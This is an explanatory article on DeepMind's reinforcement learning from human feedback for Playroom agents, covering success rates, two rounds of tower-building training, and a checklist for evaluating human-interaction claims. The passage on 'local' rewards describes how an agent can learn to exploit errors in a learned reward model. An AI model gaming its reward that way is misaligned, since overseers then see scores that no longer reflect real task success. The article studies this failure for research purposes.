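This agent also gave more weight to later rewards than the 2020 Playroom agent did. If it made 3.75 decisions a second, as its 2021 predecessor did, its discount factor of 0.96 gave a reward ten seconds away about 22% of its value. For the 2020 agent, a reward one second away counted for about as much.

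The new agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, significantly more often than the clone. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, so people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent also finished tasks faster than the clone, and on the difficult recorded situations it did better than a clone more than twice its size. It improved more at moving and handling objects than at answering questions.

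This is good evidence that the whole procedure works with people, at least for tasks like these. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning by itself helps, because the new agent also benefited from millions of human judgments that weren't used to train the clone. Cloning the co-pilots' corrections would have been a useful comparison, since it would also have used human data about the agent's mistakes.

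### Two rounds of tower building

The team then repeated the procedure for a single kind of task, building towers. People asked the cloned agent for towers of particular objects or in particular places, and raters marked the episodes. The team fitted a reward to the marks and trained a new agent. People then played with the new agent, and the team added these episodes to the data, updated the reward and trained another agent. DeepMind published these success rates for recorded tower-building situations:

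| Solver | Human-agent episodes used for its reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | 28% |
| After round 1 | 55,000 | 57% |
| After round 2 | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | Not applicable | 61% |

The team thought the second round was necessary because a reward learned from human judgments is *local*, meaning it is reliable only for behaviour close to what the raters have seen. Suppose the clone usually fails by picking up the wrong object. Most of the raters' marks will then help the reward distinguish right objects from wrong ones. The next agent picks up the right objects but fails when a tall tower starts to lean, a situation the raters have rarely seen. The reward may be wrong there, and reinforcement learning can then train the agent to exploit the error. The Playroom's evaluation model had a similar weakness.

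The experiment doesn't quite prove this explanation, because the second reward model had more than twice as much data as well as fresh behaviour to learn from. To separate the two effects, the team could have collected the additional 66,000 episodes with the original clone and trained a third agent on those.

Marks can also make an agent short-sighted. To build a tower in a crowded corner, a solver may first have to clear away some toys. If raters usually mark knocking things over as an error, the agent may avoid this step even when it is the only way to finish. Judging longer stretches of behaviour would help, but would make it harder to work out which action was responsible for each judgment.

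How much human data is needed depends on what the data is for. Tower building took 121,000 episodes because people had to supply both the requests and the judgments. Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of recorded driving because a program could score the result, although live tests would have required more time from people.

### A checklist for claims that an agent works with people

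- Did people interact with the agent in real time? Simulated users and replayed setters can support the claim, but they can't replace this test.
- Could the people reply, refuse or give up? An agent that follows single instructions well may still handle a conversation badly.
- Who chose the tasks? If people chose freely, check whether weaker agents got easier requests. If the developer chose, check whether the tasks resemble what people ask for in normal use.
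- Does the score include every attempt? An average over agreed deals, for example, hides the negotiations that failed.
- Did the agent train on the test's own reward, simulator or judge? If so, look for a result that depends on none of them.
- Which people set the human standard? Average players, experts and people who are new to the controls can score very differently on the same tasks.
- How many people took part, and how many times did the developer train the agent? Thousands of episodes with four people say little about a fifth person, and one good training run may have been lucky.
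- How did a simpler agent do with the same people and tasks? Without this comparison, a high score may only mean that the tasks were easy.
- Is the tested version the one in use? After retraining, the agent may fail in new ways, and people may change how they treat it.
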